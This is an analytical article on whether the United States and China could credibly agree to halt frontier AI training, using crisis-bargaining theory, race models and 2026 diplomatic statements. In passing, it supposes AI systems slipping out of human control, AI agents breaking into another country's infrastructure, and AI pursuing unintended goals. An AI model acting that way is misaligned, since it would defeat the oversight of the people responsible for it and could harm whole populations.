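# Can States Credibly Commit to Halting Frontier AI Training? Hidden Resolve and Crisis Bargaining

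## What is a credible commitment to halt frontier AI training?

A state's promise to stop developing more capable AI systems is a credible commitment if other states expect the state to keep it because doing so will be in its interest when the time comes. The question arises mainly between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Each government would have to believe that the other had stopped and would not resume, and neither knows how much the other would risk to avoid stopping. Political scientists study such disputes as crisis bargaining, in which either side can break off negotiations and harm both. Most of their work concerns war and nuclear weapons, so adapting it to AI takes some care.

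### What a state would stop, and what it could keep

Developers train an AI model by running huge quantities of data through specialised chips, often for months, and adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Frontier training runs are meant to produce AI systems more capable than any that exist. A halt stops those runs for a set time or until some condition holds. A slowdown limits their pace, for instance by capping the computing power a run may use.

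During a halt, people could keep using existing models, companies could keep selling them, and laboratories could train small or specialised systems and study the safety of the ones they have. The boundary is harder to draw for work that improves models without a giant new training run. Developers train finished models further, and researchers find methods that get the same performance out of fewer chips. A state that stopped only its largest runs could advance by both routes, so a strict halt might have to cover some research too, and research would be much harder for inspectors to see than a data centre.

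The definition also favors states that are behind. It measures new systems against the best in the world, so a state that trails by a year could train for most of that year without making anything more capable than what its rival already has. Read literally, a one-year halt on frontier training would bind the leader from the first day and barely restrict the follower. The leader would presumably ask both sides to stop where they stand, but the follower will object because that would preserve the leader's advantage.

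### Resolve, threats and assurances

Suppose state A is about a year ahead of state B in frontier AI. Both worry about loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside effective human control and harms its developer and the developer's rivals. A proposes that both halt training for a year at their current levels. B would like a halt, but not one that keeps it in second place, and it can hold out for better terms while both keep training.

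How long B holds out depends on its resolve, meaning how much a state will suffer or risk rather than give way on the issue in dispute. Suppose, for illustration, that a cautious B would run a 5% chance of disaster rather than sign A's terms, and a determined B would run a 25% chance. B's resolve is private information, because B's leaders know which description fits them and A's leaders cannot observe it. A can't find out by asking. Even a cautious B has reason to claim to be determined, since a worried A might then offer better terms. B likewise can't tell whether A would really go on racing after a refusal.

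A might threaten to cut off B's chip supply unless B stops training. But A also has to assure B that, if B stops, A will leave the chip supply alone and stop its own training. If B expects A to keep training regardless, B has little reason to stop, however frightening the threat. The threat and the assurance can also work against each other. Tight control over B's chip supply makes A's threat believable, but it also makes B nervous about how A will use that control once B has stopped.

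A sincere commitment may still not be credible. State A's leaders may fully intend to halt training when they sign, but if a secret training run eight months later would give A a lasting advantage, state B should ask whether A's leaders will still want to comply then.

### Why rivals miss deals that both prefer

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon posed the general problem of why rational leaders fail to find a settlement that both sides would prefer to war. Such a settlement should nearly always exist, because war destroys lives and wealth.

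Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 100 to each, and A has a 60% chance of winning a war that would cost each side the equivalent of 10. A's expected payoff from fighting is 60 − 10 = 50, and B's is 40 − 10 = 30, so both would do better with any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 70. More generally, if the prize is worth 1, A's chance of winning is *p*, and the two sides' costs are *a* and *b*, both prefer peace when A's share is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. That range is *a* + *b* wide, so it exists whenever fighting has any cost, provided that the states can divide the prize and neither likes risk for its own sake.

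Fearon's first answer is that states have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. Suppose B counts its costs of war as 2, but A believes B counts them as 10. B expects 38 from fighting, so it will refuse any split that gives A more than 62. A demands 68 because it assumes B's costs are 10, and the two go to war, even though both would have preferred a split of 60 to 40. B could have announced its true costs beforehand, but A would have had no reason to believe it, because a B with costs of 10 would have made the same announcement in the hope of a better offer.

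Fearon's other main answer is the commitment problem. A deal that both sides prefer to war can fail because both know that one of them will later gain by breaking it. This can happen even when neither side has secrets. Suppose everyone can see that B is growing and that A's chance of winning a war will fall from 60% to 30%. B promises to respect the current split for good, but A knows that a stronger B will do better by demanding a new one. If the coming loss is large enough relative to the cost of war, A does better to fight now. Fearon found a similar problem where striking first brings a large advantage, since neither side can then trust the other not to attack first.

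As in a war, two states racing to train frontier AI can fail to reach an agreement that both would prefer. If the race carries a real risk of disaster, both may prefer some joint halt to racing on, depending on how much each values winning.

Each government has private information. Neither can observe the other's resolve, and each has an incomplete view of the other's progress. Public estimates of that progress differ. Donald Trump put the American lead at "at least a year", possibly a year and a half, in remarks reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Earlier the same month, The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* described worries in the US about Chinese open-weight models (models whose developers publish the trained parameters) that come close to American ones at a fraction of the cost to users. Both accounts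 can be true, since laboratories don't publish everything they have, but they suggest different terms for a halt. A government could resolve the doubt by showing its rival what its laboratories can do, but that might give away what it wants to protect.

A further difficulty, absent from Fearon's simple case, is disagreement about the danger itself. Generals on both sides know roughly how terrible war is, but experts still dispute how dangerous frontier training is. Two governments could therefore disagree about the risk in good faith, and each could mistake the other's view for a bluff.

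The commitment problem looks at least as bad. A hidden run during a halt could bring a large gain before anyone noticed. Even without cheating, a state could use the halt to stockpile chips and refine its methods, and come out much stronger. The problem gets worse as the prize becomes more decisive. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes Trump as saying in November that "Whoever wins SI wins" ("SI", for super intelligence, is his preferred name for AI). Taken at face value, this describes a prize the two countries can't divide. Fearon considered indivisible prizes as another explanation for war but gave them less weight, because states can usually include something else in the trade.

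### Where Washington and Beijing stand

As of December 2026, neither government has publicly offered to halt or slow frontier training, either on its own or if the other did the same.

The American side has refused outright to pause. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. At a Breitbart News event in Washington on 8 September, he added that if China pulled away in AI, nothing else would matter. On 26 September, the day after Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit ended, Trump told reporters that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because America was ahead.

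The two men gave different reasons. Bessent said America can't stop because China won't, which is a problem of assurance. If he means it, convincing evidence that China would stop might change the American position. Trump's reason was to keep America's lead, and a Chinese promise to stop, however believable, wouldn't remove that motive unless the terms preserved the lead. It is hard to say which reason governs American policy, and the remarks don't show how much risk Washington would bear. According to the Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, Bessent's comments appeared to be aimed at Americans who object to large data centres near their homes. An administration privately open to a joint halt might have talked to that audience in the same way.

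China's position is warmer in tone but no more specific. At his meeting with Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, doesn't mention a halt. Xi's wording is as compatible with unlimited training under human supervision as with a halt, and it doesn't specify anything that China would stop doing. Trump's claim that Beijing wants to stop American progress is his own interpretation, not a Chinese proposal. If both that claim and Bessent's claim that China won't pause are right, China wants the United States to halt alone. An assurance would have to overcome that fear, though neither man offered evidence for it in these remarks.

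The governments have agreed only to talk. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed plans for a formal dialogue on AI governance, the *South China Morning Post* (SCMP) reported. Officials held the first round in September as part of the regular trade negotiations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired it, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China-US AI dialogue gets under way").

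At the Washington summit later that month, the presidents turned the talks into a standing dialogue for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and added a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' texts, which match almost word for word apart from the American use of "SI". Bessent described some of the agenda in a New York speech on 10 November, saying the two sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). According to a companion report, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), this came with no commitment to slow development.

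The incident channel could still provide a narrow kind of assurance. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche describes the case it would have to handle. If AI agents from one country got into sensitive infrastructure in the other, it is unclear how the first government would persuade the second that the attack wasn't deliberate. A hotline lets the first government say so quickly, but it doesn't make the statement believable or address who is training what. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu raises the more basic questions of whether the text defines an "incident" and who staffs each end of the line.

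The Shenzhen meeting added little in writing. The Chinese readout records an agreement to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and the White House had not yet released its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* was published. The most concrete result came from Bessent, who told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. No written statement from the talks contains this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it. The lack of a text is all the more striking because, on the same day in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi joined Russia in a written declaration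 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

At his press conference on 20 November, Trump said the two countries could work together on safeguards. He also signalled that restrictions on advanced chips would stay. Days before the summit, his Commerce Department had tightened those controls to stop Chinese firms from using American chips through data centres in third countries. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

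Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would "never have a problem" while both men stayed in charge, CNA reported. As a commitment, that remark binds only the two men, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. He has had less room to deliver since Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, as the economist Guo Shan told CNA. American policy could shift towards a halt as well as away from one, since Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, has called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency". But the current president can't tell a Chinese negotiator what Washington will do halfway through a long halt.

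UDN reported beforehand that the next AI dialogue would be on 27 November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027.

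## When would a state prefer a halt to a race?

Bessent's reason for refusing to pause is that China won't. That reason is consistent with America pausing if China did, but also with America continuing to train so that it wins the race. Game theorists distinguish these cases by asking what a state's best response would be to each action its rival might take.

The table lists the games relevant to a halt. An outcome is stable if neither state could do better by changing only its own choice.

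| Game | Best reply if the rival halts | Best reply if the rival races | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | Race | Both race, though both would prefer a joint halt |
| Trust game | Halt | Race | Both halt, or both race |
| Chicken | Race | Halt | One halts and the other races |
| Harmony | Halt | Halt | Both halt |
| Only the leader wants to stop | Leader halts, follower races | Leader halts, follower races | The leader halts and the follower races |

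Many writers call the trust game a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Babic and Wong (2026) argued in *Fortune* that competition between America and China over AI looks more like a stag hunt than a race. But part of the benefit they see in cooperating is avoiding dangerous misunderstandings, and a government could want that without wanting to halt any training.

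### The Roussel model

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, worked out the conditions that separate these games. In their model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. One of them then builds artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work, and the result is either safe or catastrophic for both.

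A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W*, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1. A catastrophe costs each state *C*, the cost of losing control, which can be larger than 1. When *W* = 1, a state that loses safely gets nothing, and a government with *C* = 0 regards catastrophe as no worse than a safe victory for its rival. For a government with *C* = 4, the gap between losing safely and catastrophe is four times the gap between winning and losing safely.

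A state's safety level, *s*, is the chance that its ASI turns out safe if it wins. Pausing sets *s* at 1 and racing sets it at 0.85, so a racing winner causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. If a state's own safety level is *s*₁ and its rival's is *s*₂, its expected payoff is

P(win) × [*s*₁ − (1 − *s*₁)*C*] + P(lose) × [*s*₂(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*₂)*C*].

The chance of winning depends on the capability gap, Δ, and on what Roussel and colleagues call technological uncertainty, σ. The gap combines factors such as computing power, research progress and GDP. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races against a pausing rival moves the gap by 1 − *s*, or 0.15, in its own favour. Even a slight edge nearly decides the contest when σ is small, but luck matters more as σ grows.

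Roussel and colleagues present σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build ASI. Their formula doesn't really capture that, because the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them always builds it.

To find when a state would pause, they set its payoff from pausing equal to its payoff from racing and solved for *C*. Let *q* be the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and let *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. If its rival pauses, the state does best to pause too when

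*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *q* − 1.

If its rival races, the state does best to pause only when

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × *q* − 1.

### Two equal states

Suppose the states are level, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and σ = 0.1. If both race or both pause, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins 82% of the time. The payoff formula then gives the following results for three values of *C*.

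| *C* | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

At *C* = 1 the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both end up with 0.28 when they could have had 0.50 if both had paused. At *C* = 4 they are in a trust game, where a state does better by pausing if its rival pauses and by racing if its rival races. At *C* = 10 a state does better by pausing whatever its rival does.

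When *C* is below about 1.6, racing is the only stable outcome, and Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. When *C* is above about 8.9, each state pauses regardless of what the other does, which they call Safe Harmony. They call the range in between Trust.

The border is as high as 8.9 because a state that pauses alone does little to prevent catastrophe. Its rival will probably win the race anyway, so the chance of catastrophe falls only from 15% to about 12%, while the pausing state's chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%. A government would have to fear catastrophe intensely to accept that trade.

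If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 68% of the time rather than 82%. Racing is then less advantageous, so the borders fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. A smaller prize also lowers the borders. With *W* at 0.7 and σ back at 0.1, they are about 0.8 and 5.9.

### A leader and a follower

Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 90% of the time if both race or both pause, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1 again. At *C* = 2, if the follower races, the leader expects a payoff of 0.57 from pausing and 0.47 from racing. It pauses, because it is likely to win anyway and would rather win safely. But if the leader pauses, the follower can raise its chance of winning from 10% to 33% by racing. That raises its expected payoff from 0.10 to 0.18, so it races.

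Roussel and colleagues call this world Subversion. With these numbers it covers values of *C* from about 1.0 to 3.7, and above 3.7 both states pause. There is no trust game here. Under the formulas, the trust game disappears once the leader would win about four times in five, because a leader that secure doesn't need the follower's restraint in order to pause. The remaining difficulty is the follower's ambition, which better assurances from the leader would not change.

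In this model, a state that has paused can beat a racing one two times in three because "pausing" amounts to building ASI slowly and carefully. When both states pause, one of them still wins, and wins safely. A halt to frontier training is different because a state that has really stopped can't win while the halt lasts.

Suppose that a halted state has no chance against a racing one, and that a joint halt keeps an even contest open for later, worth 0.5 to each. With *W* = 1, a state whose rival races gets −0.15*C* if it halts and 0.425 − 0.15*C* if it races too. Racing is better however large *C* is, because the rival's training creates the full 15% risk either way. But a joint halt is still better than racing alone once *C* passes about 2.3. Safe Harmony therefore disappears, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *C* is below about 2.3 and a trust game when it is above.

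The model also overstates leaders' willingness to halt. It assumes that a leader keeps its 90% chance of winning when both states pause, so the leader loses nothing by agreeing. In a real halt, the follower might use the time to catch up, and the leader might then prefer an unsafe race to a joint halt. Trump's stated reason for refusing to slow down, that America is ahead, is consistent with that preference. None of the model's four worlds includes a state with this preference, because the payoff formula always gives both states more when both pause than when both race.

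### What the 15% assumption does

Roussel and colleagues took the 15% from surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes, depending on the question's wording. The surveys are a reasonable guide to how worried researchers are about advanced AI in general, but they don't isolate the extra danger of racing compared with pausing, which is what *s* has to represent. The model treats pausing as perfectly safe.

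The borders between these games shift a lot if the assumed risk of catastrophe changes. Suppose racing carried a 5% risk but gave a state the same boost to its chances of winning. At parity, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, racing would be the only stable outcome up to a *C* of about 6.8, and a state would pause against a racing rival only if *C* were above about 32. Two governments that agreed on how bad a catastrophe would be could therefore face different games if one trusted its engineers more and so estimated a lower risk.

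The published formulas don't let us directly vary the danger of racing on its own, because *s* also sets the speed gained from racing. Making the race safer therefore makes it slower. That may often be true in practice, but it is an assumption about engineering, and it would be false if a laboratory found a way to reduce the danger with little loss of speed.

The states also choose only once, so neither can observe what the other does and respond. A negotiated halt would mostly involve this kind of monitoring and response. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest a sequential game as future work.

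### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Despite its title, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a RAND model that contains both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust game. Many people who think a halt is impossible say that the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can substitute for people in most or all economically and militarily relevant thinking. Two equal countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. The country that develops AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the cautious country comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. And if either accelerates, both pay a shared cost *c*, which represents the risk of catastrophe. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

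(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and in a trust game when the inequality runs the other way.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. If coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20 and *x* is 0.2, that gain is 0.3 × 80 = 24. With a shared cost of 10, both countries accelerate. With a shared cost of 40, both would keep to the baseline as long as each expected the other to. Roussel and colleagues make essentially the same comparison, with more variables. If the catastrophe has a 15% chance of happening, a *c* of 24 means a disaster costing 160, which is twice the difference between first and second place and close to the 1.6 in the parity example. So the dispute over the prisoner's dilemma is mostly about the size of the danger and the prize, and much less about the logic of the game.

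The two models do differ on how a state acts when its rival is already racing. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, one accelerating country is enough to create the full shared danger. A country that holds back then faces the same danger with worse odds of coming first, so it always accelerates if its rival does. The same is true in the version of the Roussel model with a real halt. In the original Roussel model, holding back reduces the danger slightly because the careful state may still win, and Safe Harmony depends entirely on that reduction.

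Under the same assumption about the shared danger, Abraham and colleagues consider a game of chicken unrealistic, because in their model the cautious country would have to be more likely to win. They add that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% if one state races but 30% if both do, because each cuts corners to stay ahead of the other. If a halted state still can't win, a joint halt is still worth 0.5, and *C* is 4, then racing alone is worth 0.75, more than a joint halt. But halting while the rival races is worth −0.20, and racing alongside it is worth −0.85. Each state wants to race if the other halts and to halt if the other races, as in the game of chicken, so each has reason to hold out and hope that the other gives way. Competition plausibly makes both sides more reckless, so chicken deserves more attention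 than it gets in these models.

### Whether repetition helps

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. In each round, it fails to arrive with probability *p*, and both countries earn a payoff from ordinary progress in the meantime. In game theory, repetition can sustain cooperation because a player who cheats now can expect punishment later.

In one version of the repeated game, both countries stay cautious until either accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. If AGI seems far enough away, this arrangement holds as long as each country is better off each round when both are cautious than when both accelerate. But if each country instead fixes its pace at the start, joint caution holds only if each is better off each round than it would be accelerating alone. That condition seems harder to meet, since the country with better AI would presumably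 have better products to sell.

*Why I think pause is impossible*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the first superintelligence might end the game, leaving no later rounds in which to punish a cheat. Abraham and colleagues already allow for that by having AGI end the game. But the objection gets stronger as *p* falls, because a threat to accelerate later deters little when AGI may arrive in the next round. A halt that depends on future punishment would therefore be weakest when both sides think they are close to AGI.

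*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is more pessimistic about repeated play. It starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China both choose sabotage, even though mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth. It then adds destabilising "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition worse. It finds conditions that could support cooperation only when it includes cumulative dangers such as misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers didn't intend) and the spread of the technology.

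Root's disagreement with Abraham and colleagues over repetition may come from the choices each gives to countries. Abraham and colleagues let countries only speed up or slow down, whereas Root lets them damage each other, and a longer game gives them more chances to do that.

### What the winner gets

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to ASI is a trust game under the same assumptions people use to recommend racing. It grants that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to protect their survival.

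On those assumptions, a state may well build ASI out of fear. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which America sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds ASI, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America holds back. America regards a decisive Chinese advantage as no better than losing control, so it builds. But if it were sure that China would hold back, building would only add a 10% chance of losing control. They illustrate the resulting game with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone.

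The ranking depends on an assumption about what states want. A state that cares only about survival gains little from ASI if nobody else is building it. A state that wants dominance, or the wealth that ASI might bring, could value racing alone at more than 10, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. The argument is therefore a strong reply to people who say that America must race in self-defence, but a much weaker one to people who want dominance or wealth.

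In the Roussel model, a larger prize (*W*) makes racing more attractive, but Katzke and Futerman think a decisive prize also makes the race more dangerous, because a nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent might attack its rival's data centres before the ASI was finished. The Roussel model leaves out preventive war. Katzke and Futerman add that a military leap sudden enough to be decisive would also be the hardest to control, and that whoever controlled the ASI could overpower their own government. If both effects are real, it isn't clear whether belief in a decisive prize makes a halt harder or easier to agree on.

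James Fearon doubts that the prize would be decisive. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI is unlikely to let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or block their use. Nobody could test such an attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys or cut its systems off from outside networks. If Fearon is right, *W* is well below 1 and the temptation to race is smaller. However, Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders will act on what they believe about AGI, even if they are wrong.

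Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise doubt that a winner could dominate, since a rival might steal its models or sabotage its data centres. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and restraint alone 0. They then lower the value of racing alone to 3 and of a mutual race to 1. Racing alone is now exactly as good as mutual restraint, which puts the game on the border between a prisoner's dilemma and a trust game. They argue that cooperation has further benefits, which would break the tie. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

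By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that even a huge shared catastrophe wouldn't deter states from racing. It treats the race as a contest over who moves first, in which the harm from a catastrophe falls on everyone alike and so doesn't affect any state's choice. This is sensible if nobody can stop the race. But if two states could agree that neither will move, the catastrophe should affect their decision, because they would avoid it by agreeing.

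### Which game describes Washington and Beijing?

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control. They cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures; the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which 28 countries signed that November; and the national AI safety institutes that followed. They conclude that the conditions for a moratorium may be closer to being met than people assume.

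This evidence shows that officials have become more worried, but it shows little about *C*, which depends on how they would compare a catastrophe with losing to a rival. Most of it also predates the American refusals of September 2026. The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, is more careful and treats whether the conditions hold today as a separate question.

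The leaders' statements are limited evidence of these values. Xi's insistence that AI remain under human control suggests that he puts some weight on *C*, though not how much. Trump's "Whoever wins SI wins" implies a *W* of 1. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China pulled away in AI, taken literally, means that losing to China would be as bad as anything that could happen, which implies a *C* of 0. In the Roussel model, a government with those values would race whatever its rival did if the two were level. But Bessent was apparently addressing a domestic audience, and he may never have had to decide whether extinction would be worse.

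## What does hidden resolve do to negotiations over a halt?

Two governments can both prefer a joint halt to a race and still fail to agree on one. They have to settle terms, such as how many chips each may keep running and whether the government that is behind may catch up before it stops. The more a government fears a race, the worse the terms it will accept, so each wants to know how much the other fears one, but neither can see this. Once they agree on terms, each also has to judge whether the other will stop, which depends on the same hidden fear.

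### How much to demand

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon studied the choice of terms with a model in which state A makes a single demand and state B either accepts it or fights. In a negotiation over a halt, B would either accept A's terms or refuse them, and if it refused, both states would race.

As in the territorial example, the whole stake is worth 1, and A expects a share *p* of it if talks break down. A breakdown has a cost of *a* for A and *b* for B. These costs are relative to the stake, so a state that cares intensely about coming out ahead has a low cost even if it takes the danger seriously. B is determined when *b* is low.

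Suppose A demands *p* + *d*, where *d* is the extra share it asks for beyond what a race would bring. B accepts if *b* is at least *d*. If A knew *b*, it would set *d* equal to it, B would accept, and talks would never break down. But suppose A knows only that *b* lies between 0 and some maximum *m*, with every value equally likely. B then refuses with probability *d*/*m*, and A's expected payoff is

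(1 − *d*/*m*)(*p* + *d*) + (*d*/*m*)(*p* − *a*).

A larger *d* brings A more when B accepts but makes B more likely to refuse. A does best at *d* = (*m* − *a*)/2, which gives a chance of breakdown of

(1 − *a*/*m*)/2.

With *a* at 0.1 and *m* at 0.4, A asks for an extra 0.15 and talks break down 37.5% of the time. A could avoid the risk by asking for nothing extra, but the gamble gives it about 0.056 more on average. Political scientists call this the risk-return trade-off. Fearon proved that it holds for a wide range of beliefs about B's cost, as long as A's cost is small enough.

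The formula has some odd implications for AI. The table takes *p* to be 0.6 and varies how much each side fears a breakdown.

| A's cost | B's highest possible cost | Extra share A demands | Chance of breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 37.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.35 | about 44% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 37.5% |

If A alone becomes more afraid, it asks for less and the risk of a breakdown falls. But if both costs double, the risk stays the same, because A exploits B's greater fear by asking for more. If A learns only that B might be terrified, the risk rises. So neither a frightening incident nor the fear of war would necessarily make a deal more likely. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, uses Fearon's explanations to argue for a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops ASI. That risk would make a breakdown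 worse for both sides without necessarily making it less likely.

Ruling out a fearless B would help. If A were sure that B's cost was at least 0.15, A would make the same demand as in the table's top row, and B would always accept it. Two governments that disagreed about the worst case could therefore still benefit from agreeing on a minimum level of danger. The comparison of testing methods that Bessent described might help them reach such an agreement, though he didn't present it as preparation for a halt.

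### Why B can't just tell A

B could try to spare both sides the gamble by telling A how much it fears a breakdown. Fearon added this step to his model and found that A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the overall risk stays the same, because a frightened B would say whatever a determined one would. (The proof assumes that A doesn't pick among demands at random.)

One of his examples is the July 1914 crisis. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. This turned out to be true. But three days earlier the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and such verbal warnings did little to change German leaders' minds.

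States may also have reasons to hide their strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan and refused to compromise. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had far better intelligence about Russian forces and had built an offensive strategy on it, but they could hardly show the Russians either one. A government whose laboratories have found a much cheaper way to train models is in a similar position, since proving its strength could reveal the method.

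Disagreement about the danger of AI also complicates negotiations. Fearon argues that fully rational governments with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so a lasting disagreement means either that one side has evidence the other lacks or that their analysts reason differently about a hard problem. Both seem likely here. A could show B evidence that A's newest systems are hard to control, but B should discount whatever it can't check, because A can get better terms by frightening B. Trump suspects that China wants to stop American progress because America is ahead, which would lead him to discount Chinese warnings. Tests that each government could repeat on its own systems would be harder to dismiss.

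Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, is more optimistic about talk. In his model, a threatened state can build arms, find new allies or strike first, as well as back down or stand firm. In that setting, statements alone can change what states believe about each other's intentions. Something similar might happen with AI. If B declares that it will race, A may tighten its chip controls and press its allies to do the same. That risk may deter B from bluffing to get somewhat better terms, so A could learn something from the declaration. But the prospect of tighter controls also gives a determined B a reason to keep quiet, and A may then mistake it for a cautious one.

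### What no procedure can avoid

Banks (1990), in *Equilibrium Behavior in Crisis Bargaining Games*, showed that some conclusions about settlements and the risk of war hold for any bargaining procedure, whether it consists of a single demand or includes the counter-offers, mediation and long adjournments of real negotiations. He considered disputes in which only one side has private information about what it would gain from war. The more that side would gain, the better it does from a settlement and the more likely war becomes.

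In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) extended the analysis to disputes in which each side has private information. They assume that either side can reject a settlement and fight. This assumption suits AI because either government can resume training on its own.

Their method relies on a theorem called the revelation principle. For any negotiation, however complicated, that both states play as well as they can, a simpler procedure produces the same results. In this procedure, each state privately reports its resolve or strength to a neutral body, which announces either terms or a breakdown, and neither state can gain by lying. So if no such procedure can achieve a result, no negotiation can.

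Suppose a procedure never broke down, and gave B 45% of the stake if it reported being determined and 35% if it reported being cautious. A cautious B would claim to be determined. To keep B honest without any risk of breakdown, the procedure has to offer a determined B and a cautious B the same terms on average. Fey and Ramsay prove this in general. A state can do better by being more resolved only if talks might break down.

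When states are uncertain only about each other's costs of a breakdown, some procedures always produce agreement. An arbitrator could give each state the share it would expect from a race, which in the earlier example is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Both would accept because they would save the cost of racing. If each state's cost might be as low as zero, these are the only average terms that guarantee agreement.

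However, A has little reason to go to the arbitrator if it can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, because it expects about 0.656 from that gamble. B can't reliably buy A's consent, even though arbitration would benefit B by about 0.12 on average, which is more than A would lose. A would have to ask for a payment without knowing B's cost, and a B that didn't fear a race at all would refuse to pay, which brings back the risk.

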